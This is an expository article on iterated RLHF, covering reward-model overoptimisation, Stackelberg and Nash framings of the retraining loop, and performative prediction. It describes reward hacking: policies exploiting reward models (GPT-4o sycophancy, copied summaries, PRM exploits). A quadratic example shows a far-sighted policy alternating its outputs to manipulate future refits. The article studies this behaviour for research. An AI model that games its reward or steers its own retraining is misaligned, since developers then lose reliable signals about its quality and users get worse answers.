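# Repeated Retraining of Reward Models: Stackelberg Games and Performative Stability

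## How reward models are trained, exploited and retrained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models to give answers that people prefer. Developers ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so it scores some answers far higher than people would, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce those answers. A common remedy is to collect comparisons on the new answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Each round of retraining changes the answers the policy produces, and therefore the data used in the next round.

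### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry loss

The method took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without showing them the game's score. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text at OpenAI. Their labellers chose the best of four story continuations or summaries.

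In the simplest case a preference label records, for a prompt x and two responses y₀ and y₁, which response a person chose. The reward model is a function r_φ(x, y), with parameters φ, that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. To connect the number to the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

P(y₀ ≻ y₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₀)))

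The left side is the predicted probability that a person prefers y₀. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing φ to minimise the loss

L(φ) = − average over labelled pairs of log P(preferred response ≻ rejected response | x)

which is large when the reward model put high confidence on the response that people rejected. Two properties of this loss matter later. Only differences in score enter it, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. And it averages over the labelled pairs alone, so a kind of response that appears in none of them has no direct effect on φ. Whatever the reward model returns for such a response is extrapolation.

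The labels are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way comparisons, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment of story continuations and 46% of the time on summaries. Developers want the score to track the true utility U, the actual value of a response, but the labels measure U imprecisely.

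### The KL penalty and the drift away from the data

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy π_θ, with parameters θ, to

maximise E[r_φ(x, y)] − λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. It is zero when the two are identical. The strength λ sets the price of moving. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it keeps the responses varied, it keeps them coherent, and it holds the policy near the region where the reward model's scores are valid.

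How firmly does it hold? With unlimited training, the best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_φ(x, y) / λ)

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that scores had a standard deviation of one over the reference policy's outputs, and for news summaries they set λ to 0.1. At that setting, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one response against another by e¹⁰, about 22,000, if the first scores one standard deviation higher. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it still shifts probability toward responses that the reference policy almost never wrote. Because the reward model learned from labels on responses that the reference policy did write, the policy moves, by design, toward responses where the reward model has the least data.

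In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy's true reward changes as it trains against an imperfect reward model. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy trained, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. Training past that peak is overoptimisation, and a kind of response that the reward model scores well above its true utility is an exploit.

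For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b moves the peak further out. Gao and colleagues found that b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues expect that the gold score falls mainly because the policy produces responses outside the reward model's training data, though they did not isolate this cause experimentally. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model extends that rule to lengths it has no data on, where it no longer holds, and the policy writes at those lengths. If the small model's errors were only well-behaved random noise around the truth, some responses would be selected for lucky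 errors, but the gold score would still rise, more slowly than the small model's. In their runs, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score available at a given distance, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy earns high reward-model scores on new prompts too. He concludes that the problem is the measure, not generalisation. This is right about the policy but less convincing about the reward model, which, on Gao and colleagues' explanation, fails because it generalises badly to unfamiliar responses. If they are right, the obvious fix is to collect new labels on those responses.

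Collecting more labels of the old kind helps only weakly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models responses as having independent, normally distributed values and proves that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The law fitted well (R² between 97% and 99%) in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows with log M, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs for labelling knows nothing about the rewards. A second round of labelling breaks that assumption, because earlier labels have already shaped the policy that generates the new pairs.

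### From one round to many

Iterated RLHF starts with a policy π₀, typically a model already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. The developer samples two responses from π₀ for each prompt, collects labels and fits the reward model. Training against that reward model, with the KL penalty, yields π₁. In the second round the developer samples from π₁ instead, so the new pairs reflect whatever reward model errors π₁ has learned to exploit. People label these pairs, the developer refits the reward model, and training against the refitted version yields π₂.

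In the length exploit, π₁ writes far too much. If a new pair contains a long-winded answer and a more concise one, labellers prefer the concise one, and the refitted reward model stops rewarding length. But if every answer from π₁ is equally long-winded, no pair exposes the fault, because a comparison only ranks the two answers in it. This is a reason to sample from several versions of the policy at once.

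Developers also choose how often to refit the reward model. Some fit it once and freeze it. Keeping it fixed while the policy trains gives the policy a stationary objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. Christiano and colleagues instead ran policy training, labelling and reward fitting at the same time. The reward could then change during policy training, so they picked learning algorithms that tolerate this. Ziegler and colleagues refitted their reward model 19 times during one policy run and were unhappy with the arrangement. The software was complicated, a bug in any part broke the whole system, and they often noticed lapses in label quality only after a run had finished.

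They recommended a middle course of freezing the reward model while the policy trains, then collecting a large batch of labels on the new policy, refitting the reward model and repeating. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the term "iterative RLHF" only for this schedule of large batches and infrequent policy updates, not for updating after every label. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a small example from outside language modelling. It reports two rounds of this schedule on agents that followed instructions to build towers, starting with 55,000 labelled episodes and adding new data to the old before each refit.

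Refitting the reward model during training has helped in some experiments but not all. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected labels only at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and the same rally repeated endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with refitted and frozen reward models, using the same number of labels for each. Labellers preferred the policy with the refitted model 64% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of the time for summaries of news articles. Refitting made no difference on the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style. Few of these comparisons used more than one training run, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that noise affected some of their results.

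Their summarisers also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and refitting did not stop this. The policy copied 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, and labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A refit can only correct the reward model toward the labels, so an exploit that fools the labellers persists through any number of rounds.

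The clearest early evidence for large rounds comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data there. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing data and trained new reward models and policies, planning to repeat this indefinitely. Because RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, they collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once. In a controlled test, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data and another on the same number drawn evenly from the original data, rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best-scored)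 and the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so including fresh data helped even though the total amount was the same. But the test compared only two data mixtures, and retraining that helps in the first few rounds can still go wrong later.

Gao and colleagues extended their curve to many rounds on paper. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and if a and b stay the same in every round, the gains add up to

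R = d · (a − b log d + b log k)

so refitting adds b · d · log k to the true score. It does nothing about the part of the error in a, which they link to noise. The formula cannot hold for large k, as they note, since it promises gains without limit. More to the point here, constant a and b mean that each refitted reward model is as sound around its own starting policy as the first one was around π₀. Whether refitting delivers that is what an account of the loop has to establish.

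### Reports from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has described one round of such a loop that went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting the flattery. According to Lambert, the new signal reached the policy through a reward model, and the update did well on offline benchmarks and was preferred by users in trials, although expert testers thought it felt off. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily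 on short-term feedback and was changing how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

So users gave feedback on the deployed policy's outputs, the feedback changed the reward, and the next policy exploited the change. To repair this, OpenAI rolled back the update and changed the weights on the feedback. According to the software developer Simon Willison's (2025) summary of OpenAI's follow-up post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, there had been five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch. An update need not include a refitted reward model, so the count shows how often the policy changed but not how often the reward model was refitted.

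*CAFE* (2026), on agents that search for information, alternates 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one update of a critic, five times over, to keep the critic's feedback in line with the changing agent. This schedule resembles iterated RLHF, but the critic advises the agent and does not serve as its reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) concerns a model that writes critiques of answers and earns reward when its critiques resemble human ones. When the researchers measured resemblance by the share of human points that the model covered, it wrote too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalizes surplus points, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. They then told the grader to check for repetition first. Both fixes were manual changes to the scoring rule.

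*ScalePRM* (2025) reports exploits of a learned model that grades mathematical reasoning. In one, policies appended a separate problem to their answers, and the model graded that problem instead of the assigned one, giving full marks while test accuracy fell close to zero. Under reward designs that rewarded average step quality, policies split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under a different design, which divided the reward by the number of steps and had no penalties, they put the whole solution into a single step and received a score of one out of one.

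### The loop as a game, and where it might end

A similar loop occurs in classification, and Hardt and colleagues formalized it in 2016 as strategic classification. For example, an email provider trains a filter on last month's spam, spammers reword their messages to get through, and the provider retrains the filter on the new messages, after which the spammers adapt again. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) sets out the formal version. The provider commits to a rule first, which makes this a Stackelberg game (one with a leader and a follower), and each person then submits the altered input that has the highest value under the rule minus the cost of the alteration. Replacing the value with the reward model's score and the cost with the KL penalty gives the policy's objective. Podimata also distinguishes gaming, such as a loan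 applicant opening more credit cards to raise their score, from improvement, such as a student studying harder for an admission test. Policies do both, improving when Gao and colleagues' gold score rises and gaming the reward model when it falls.

Over repeated rounds, the loop may settle, so that refitting barely changes the reward model or the policy. It may cycle, as it would if a developer responded to the tiny steps in *ScalePRM* by adopting the rule that produced the single giant step, then switched back in response to that. Or each refit may close one exploit while the policy moves on to another that nobody has labelled yet, as the critique writer did. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds, starting from a similar uncertainty about whether iterated RLHF cures overoptimisation, postpones it or brings it back in different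 forms. The question is which of these outcomes occurs, and which properties of the reward model, the policy and the labels determine it.

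## Who moves first: the reward model or the policy

In spam filtering, the provider commits to a filter and the spammers respond. Iterated RLHF has no such obvious order, because the reward model shapes the policy and the policy's outputs then shape the next reward model. Researchers have modelled the loop with either side moving first. The choice matters because the same reward model, policy and labels can settle at different points depending on which side commits first and whether it anticipates the other's response.

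### Best responses and equilibria

The game has two players. One is the procedure that trains the policy to increase the KL-penalised reward from the previous section, written here as J(θ, φ). The other is the procedure that fits the reward model by reducing its loss on the labels, L(θ, φ). Both objectives depend on both sets of parameters. The loss depends on θ because the labelled outputs come from π_θ.

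A player's best response is the choice that optimizes its own objective while the other player's choice stays fixed. The policy's best response to a reward model φ is θ*(φ), and the reward model's best response to a policy θ is φ*(θ). A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ, φ) in which each is a best response to the other.

A Stackelberg game adds an order. The leader commits first, and the follower observes the commitment and plays its best response. The leader takes that response into account when choosing, so its problem has the follower's problem nested inside it:

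- if the policy leads, maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)) over θ
- if the reward model leads, minimise L(θ*(φ), φ) over φ

The solution, together with the follower's response, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Papers on RLHF often call the same structure a bilevel optimisation problem.

When the follower has only one best response, a player does at least as well by leading as it would in a Nash equilibrium, because it could commit to its Nash strategy and the follower would then play its Nash strategy too. This guarantee covers only the leader's own objective. Neither J nor L is the true utility U, so a policy that gains by leading may still produce worse answers.

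### Two orderings in the literature

Strategic classification, the formal version of the spam problem, puts the predictor first. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, do the same for the reward model in RLHF. They object that the usual loop refits the reward model as if the labelled data were fixed, even though the data depend on the policy and therefore on the reward parameters φ. They instead choose φ to maximise the likelihood of the labels on behaviour from θ*(φ), the policy that φ would produce. The gradient for φ must then include how the trained policy would change if φ changed slightly, a term that ordinary refitting leaves out. On simulated robotics tasks, they report an improvement of up to 63% in the number of samples needed to solve a task. This is evidence that the omitted term can matter, but the experiments did not test language models.

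Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, also put the reward first. Their leader designs a reward so that the follower's optimal policy behaves as the leader wants. The reward model is therefore judged by what the resulting policy does, whereas in Chakraborty and colleagues' version of RLHF it is judged by how well it predicts labels. These two criteria can favor different reward models, as the example below shows.

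Other methods let the policy move first. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues in which the language model leads, the reward model follows, and a nested optimisation searches for the Stackelberg equilibrium. SPAC, also from 2024, keeps those roles but updates both models on a single timescale, which suits it to fixed datasets with few labels.

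Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call the policy-first order the natural one. The policy's parameters determine its distribution of outputs, and the reward model can be fitted to labelled outputs only after those outputs exist. Gauthier and colleagues use this order to calculate parameter steering, the effect of the policy's present outputs on the parameters of the next reward model, discussed in the section "Policies that anticipate the next retraining".

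Both camps build on the fact that the labels describe outputs of a policy that an earlier reward model helped produce. Chakraborty and colleagues start the cycle at policy training, while Gauthier and colleagues start it at reward model training. Both are legitimate definitions, but neither definition establishes which ordering a developer's training code follows.

Readers also can't tell from the word "Stackelberg" in a title whether the reward model or the policy moves first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, sets up a game between two policies, in which one commits to an action and the other responds to it, with no scalar reward model in either role.

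### How update speed decides the order

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) identify the leader by speed: the player who updates more slowly leads, and the faster one follows. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, so the provider leads by committing to a filter and the spammers respond. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, almost all the clicks a spammer receives that week depend on the retrained filter. A sensible spammer would therefore choose emails by anticipating how the filter will be retrained in response, which makes the spammers the leaders.

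They also cite a ride-hailing case in which drivers moved first and the pricing algorithm followed. The algorithm reacts quickly to the supply of drivers, so drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the apparent shortage to push fares up, and then logged back on.

In the formal model, the slower player updates once at the start of each epoch, and the faster player then updates τ times. As τ grows, the faster player gets closer to its best response before the slower one moves again. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, a decision-maker who updates slowly reaches the equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads, and one who updates quickly reaches the one in which the agents lead.

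The proof also requires the slower player to learn from what happens after the faster one has reacted. When the agents are slower, the theorem assumes that their average loss, measured after the decision-maker's reaction, approaches that of the best fixed choice. When the decision-maker is slower, Zrnic and colleagues use a method that deploys a slightly perturbed model in each epoch, waits for the agents to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to decide which way to move. The method doesn't require a formula for the agents' response, but it takes many epochs. Their simulations ran for 50,000 epochs with models of one or two dimensions. Running that many would be impractical if each epoch meant training a language model to convergence against a candidate reward model.

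In a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, each player does at least as well by following as by leading. RLHF and strategic classification are not zero-sum, so both players may prefer the same order. Zrnic and colleagues work through a linear regression in which agents can shift their features by a distance of up to B to raise their predicted outcome, without changing the true outcome. Let b be the length of the true coefficient vector. When B = 2 and the agents follow, they shift by the full 2 and gain 0.4b in predicted outcome. When they lead, they shift by only 1 and gain 0.5b, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker put less weight on the features. The decision-maker also prefers this order, since its loss above the unavoidable noise falls from 0.4b² to 0.25b².

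Every shift in this regression is gaming, in Podimata's sense, so smaller shifts are better for prediction. But a policy can really improve by moving away from its reference, and restraining it then gives up some of that improvement.

The penalty for moving also affects how much the order matters. In another simulation, Zrnic and colleagues penalized agents by (λ/2)‖μ‖² for a shift μ. With λ = 1, the decision-maker had consistently lower loss when the agents led. With λ = 20, the gap was smaller, and in one configuration it disappeared. If the penalty is large enough, the agents barely move in either order.

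We can use this criterion to classify the RLHF schedules from the previous section. Under the large-batch schedule that Ziegler and colleagues recommended, the reward model stays fixed while the policy takes many training steps, so the reward model is the slower side and therefore the leader. Christiano and colleagues ran labelling, fitting and policy training together, which moves the reward model toward the follower's position. To be fully the follower, it would have to come close to its best fit between one policy update and the next, which is the condition Gauthier and colleagues give for their policy-first game. Their experiments meet this condition only loosely. In their linear simulation, each side takes one gradient step per round, and in their language-model experiment, both sides update once every four prompts.

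Who moves first depends on learning rates as well as the number of updates. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains a leader policy and a follower policy against each other and gives the follower the higher learning rate to match the intended order of moves. Early runs were often unstable. Standard warm-up techniques did not fix this, but starting with equal rates and gradually raising the follower's relative to the leader's did.

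An email provider controls only how fast it updates its spam filter, but an RLHF developer sets the speed of both players and writes both training algorithms, so the order of play is partly a design decision. The developer also decides whether either algorithm accounts for the other's response, and in ordinary RLHF neither does.

### Repeating the game without foresight

A single Stackelberg game consists of one commitment and one response, with the leader choosing in the knowledge of what the response will be. Iterated RLHF repeats the exchange, but ordinary training leaves that knowledge out. In each round the developer fits the reward model to the current policy's outputs, then trains the policy as if the new reward model would stay as it is:

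φ_{t+1} = φ*(θ_t), and then θ_{t+1} = θ*(φ_{t+1})

Game theorists call this alternating best responses. Gauthier and colleagues call the policy's side myopic because its training accounts for the current reward model's scores but not for the refit that its outputs will cause. The reward model's side is short-sighted too, because the refit uses outputs already collected and ignores how the new scores will change the policy's outputs.

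Suppose the alternating updates converge to a pair (θ̂, φ̂). If the best responses vary continuously, both update rules must hold at the limit, so φ̂ = φ*(θ̂) and θ̂ = θ*(φ̂). Each is a best response to the other, so the pair is by definition a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if best responses are unique, a loop that starts at a Nash equilibrium stays there.

So if the standard loop settles, it settles at the equilibrium of a game with no leader, even though one side moves before the other in every round. A reward model at that equilibrium is performatively stable, a term explained in "Stable reward models and the best reward model". The argument does not prove that the loop will settle.

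In repeated play, a player with foresight considers how its current choice will affect later rounds, as the ride-hailing drivers did. It faces the Stackelberg leader's problem if it must keep the same choice in every round, but it may be able to do better than any fixed commitment if it can change its choice between rounds.

### A quadratic example

A small example makes these differences concrete. Let a response be a single number y, with true utility

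U(y) = 2y − y²

which rises from 0 at y = 0 to a peak of 1 at y = 1 and then falls. Think of y as the amount of detail in an answer, where some detail helps and too much hurts. The reward model is a straight line, r_φ(y) = φy. It can record that more detail is better, but it has no way to represent the peak.

The policy produces one value of y, and training chooses the value that maximises

φy − (λ/2)y²

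The quadratic cost replaces the KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues justify this by taking the reference policy to be a standard normal distribution and the trained policy to be a normal distribution with mean y and a small fixed variance. The KL divergence between the two is y²/2 plus a constant, so λ times the divergence gives the cost above. The agents in Zrnic and colleagues' simulation with costly shifts minimise the negative of this same objective.

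Setting the derivative φ − λy to zero gives the policy's best response, y = φ/λ. The response map D(φ) puts all its weight on that value.

The reward model's best response is the φ that makes its prediction correct at the output it observes. That requires φy = 2y − y², so

φ = 2 − y

for any y other than 0. (At y = 0 every φ predicts the utility perfectly.) This assumes that labels reveal U directly, as Gauthier and colleagues also assume in their simplest setting. Comparisons give the same φ if people compare each output with the reference response 0 and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because U(0) = 0.

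From here on λ = 2, so the policy's best response is y = φ/2 and its objective is φy − y².

Short-sighted alternation comes to rest where both best responses hold at once. Substituting φ = 2 − y into y = φ/2 gives 2y = 2 − y, so y = 2/3 and φ = 4/3. The true utility there is 4/3 − 4/9 = 8/9, or about 0.889, and the reward model predicts the same value, so it is correct about the only output it sees.

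The alternation converges to this point. If the developer starts with φ = 2, the policy moves to y = 1, where the reward model predicts 2 but the labels are 1, so the refit gives φ = 1. The policy then moves to y = 1/2, and the next refit gives φ = 3/2. The outputs continue 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875, and their distance to 2/3 halves each round.

**The policy commits first.** A leading policy allows for the refit, which will set φ to 2 − y. Its objective becomes

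(2 − y)y − y² = 2y − 2y²

with its maximum at y = 1/2. The reward model follows with φ = 3/2, and the true utility is 0.75. The policy does better by its own objective than under alternation, 0.5 against 0.444, because producing less detail keeps the reward model's slope steep. Users do worse.

**The developer commits first.** Now the developer chooses φ to maximise the true utility of what the policy will do. Since y = φ/2, the utility is

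2(φ/2) − (φ/2)² = φ − φ²/4

with its maximum at φ = 2. The policy responds with y = 1, and utility reaches its peak of 1. Yet the reward model predicts 2 where the truth is 1. The developer has inflated the reward on purpose, to offset a penalty that would otherwise stop the policy short of the peak.

| Who commits | φ | y | Reward model predicts | True utility U | Policy's own objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
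| Nobody (short-sighted alternation) | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| The policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The developer, to maximise U | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The most useful reward model in the table is not among the most accurate. A developer who moves first and aims, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' formulation, to predict well on the data that the reward model itself induces can do no better than φ = 4/3, where the error is already zero. A developer who aims for good behaviour, as in Shen and colleagues' formulation, would choose φ = 2. Refitting also moves the model away from this better solution. The run above started at φ = 2, with utility at its peak, and the first refit corrected the overprediction but cut utility to 0.75 in the next round.

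To find φ = 2, the developer in the example must know the whole curve U and exactly how the policy will respond. Developers train reward models because they don't know U, so the example doesn't justify leaving inaccurate reward models alone.

The policy-first result shows that foresight does not always help, but it is compatible with the argument by Gauthier and colleagues that a policy with foresight avoids exploiting the reward model. At λ = 2, the penalty already holds the policy below the peak, so further restraint lowers U. Restraint helps when a short-sighted policy would overshoot the peak. With a weaker penalty, λ = 1/2, the Nash equilibrium is at y = 4/3, beyond the peak, and U is again 0.889, while a leading policy stops at y = 0.8 and reaches U = 0.96.

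Changing the update speeds does not change the equilibrium as long as neither side anticipates the other's response. Suppose the policy moves in small gradient steps and the developer fully refits the reward model after each one. The policy treats φ as fixed and follows the slope φ − 2y. After each refit φ equals 2 − y, so the slope is 2 − 3y, and the policy stops at y = 2/3 as before. A policy that allowed for the refit would follow the slope of 2y − 2y², which is 2 − 4y, and stop at 1/2. Refitting faster puts the policy in the leader's position, but the policy does not act as a leader unless it anticipates the refit. The schedules of Christiano and Ziegler therefore differ in the path the loop takes, and perhaps in whether it converges, but in this example they have the same equilibrium.

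A policy that plans over several rounds can be worse for users than one that commits to a single well-chosen output. Under a batch schedule, each round's outputs are scored by a reward model fitted to the previous round's, and a far-sighted policy could exploit the delay. At λ = 1, the policy's best constant output is y = 2/3, which earns it 0.667 per round by its own objective. If it instead alternates between y = 0.1 and y = 1.9, the reward model fitted to the low output is steep, with φ = 1.9, and that model then scores the high output. The policy averages 0.905 per round, while U is only 0.19 in every round. The ride-hailing drivers did much the same when they logged off to raise the fare. At λ = 2 alternating gains nothing, since any two alternating outputs that sum to 1 earn an average of exactly 0.5, the same as a constant 1/2. Ordinary policy training cannot plan such a strategy,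 because each round's objective contains only that round's scores.

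## Stable reward models and the best reward model

If ordinary retraining settles, it settles on a reward model that another refit would leave unchanged. That reward model isn't necessarily a good one, because it can stop changing for several reasons, some of them bad for the people who read the policy's answers. Performative prediction, the theory of predictions that influence their own targets, has exact terms for the difference between a stable model and the best one.

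### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They represent the effect with a function D that maps a model's parameters φ to the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. They leave the mechanism open, so borrowers may game the model, or the bank's decisions may alter their finances. But they assume that D stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution.

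Let ℓ(z; φ) be the loss of model φ on a data point z. The performative risk of φ is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(φ) = E_{z ∼ D(φ)} ℓ(z; φ)

Here φ appears twice, once as the cause of the data and once as the model under evaluation. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two roles in what they call the decoupled performative risk, the loss of a model φ′ on the data that φ brings about:

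DPR(φ, φ′) = E_{z ∼ D(φ)} ℓ(z; φ′)

Two definitions follow:

- φ_PS is performatively stable if φ′ = φ_PS minimises DPR(φ_PS, φ′) over all φ′
- φ_PO is performatively optimal if φ = φ_PO minimises DPR(φ, φ), which is PR(φ), over all φ

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) picture DPR as a surface over a square. Each row corresponds to a model that could have produced the data, and each column to a model being evaluated. Performative risk runs along the diagonal, where the two models are the same. The optimal model is the lowest point on the diagonal. A stable model is a point on the diagonal that is the lowest in its row, meaning that no other model does better on the data the stable model produces. Neither property implies the other, although by definition the optimal model's performative risk never exceeds a stable model's.

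Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models with biased coins. Each coin carries a mark X, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + φX. In a version with numbers in place of their symbols, the true probability is 1/2 + 0.1X + 0.25φX, so raising the predicted probability of heads raises the true probability by a quarter as much. The stable model has φ = 0.1/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.133. It predicts 63.3% heads for coins marked +1, which matches the true rate. The optimal model has φ = 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. It predicts 70% heads for the same coins, and only 65% come up heads. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232), because its predictions make the coins more biased and therefore easier to predict.

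In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. One is learning, which means fitting the present data better, and the other is steering, which means changing the data into something easier to fit, as the optimal coin model does.

### The same definitions for reward models

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply these definitions to iterated RLHF. The reward model is the predictive model, and deploying it means training a policy against it. The response map D(φ) is the distribution of that policy's outputs. People label the outputs, and ℓ is the reward model's loss on the labels. With Bradley–Terry labels, each data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one.

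The performative risk of a reward model is how badly it predicts people's judgements of the policy trained against it. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labelling the policy's outputs and refitting gives back the same reward model. It is optimal if no other reward model has a lower performative risk.

The translation requires the same reward model to lead to the same policy whenever the developer uses it. This holds, apart from randomness in training, if every round starts from the same fine-tuned model. It fails if each round continues from the last round's policy. Refits that pool old labels with new ones also depart from the definition, since the data no longer come from D(φ) alone. ("Keeping old data and resetting the policy" compares these choices.)

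In the notation of the previous section's game, DPR(φ, φ′) is L(θ*(φ), φ′). A stable reward model satisfies φ = φ*(θ*(φ)), so it is a fixed point of short-sighted alternation, and it forms a Nash equilibrium together with θ*(φ). An optimal reward model minimises L(θ*(φ), φ), so it is the leader's choice when the reward model leads and its objective is low prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues point out that in strategic classification, likewise, the performatively optimal classifier is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

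Prediction error is close to what a bank cares about, because it loses money when it misjudges borrowers, but an RLHF developer wants good answers and predicts preferences only as a means to them. Steering can therefore lower the developer's loss without improving the answers. Even if a reward model predicts every preference probability correctly, its average Bradley–Terry loss depends on how close the comparisons are. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, for two equally good responses, since the label is equally likely to go either way, and about 0.19 for a pair three points apart. An accurate reward model thus has its highest possible loss when the policy gives two equally excellent answers, and a lower loss when the policy mixes excellent answers with dreadful ones. Taken literally, performative optimality favours the reward model that produces the erratic policy.

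### The distance between stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model. The theorem has three premises:

- the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data point z
- the loss is γ-strongly convex in φ, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)φ²
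- the response map is ε-sensitive, meaning that W₁(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε‖φ − φ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Under these premises, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖φ_PO − φ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε / γ

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γd²/2. The optimal model's loss changes by at most L_z ε d when it is evaluated on its own data instead. That loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Hence γd²/2 ≤ L_z ε d, so d ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

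The theorem holds even if retraining doesn't converge or there are several stable or optimal models. If the loss also changes by at most L_φ per unit change in φ, a stable model's performative risk exceeds the optimal risk by at most 2L_z ε(L_φ + L_z ε)/γ.

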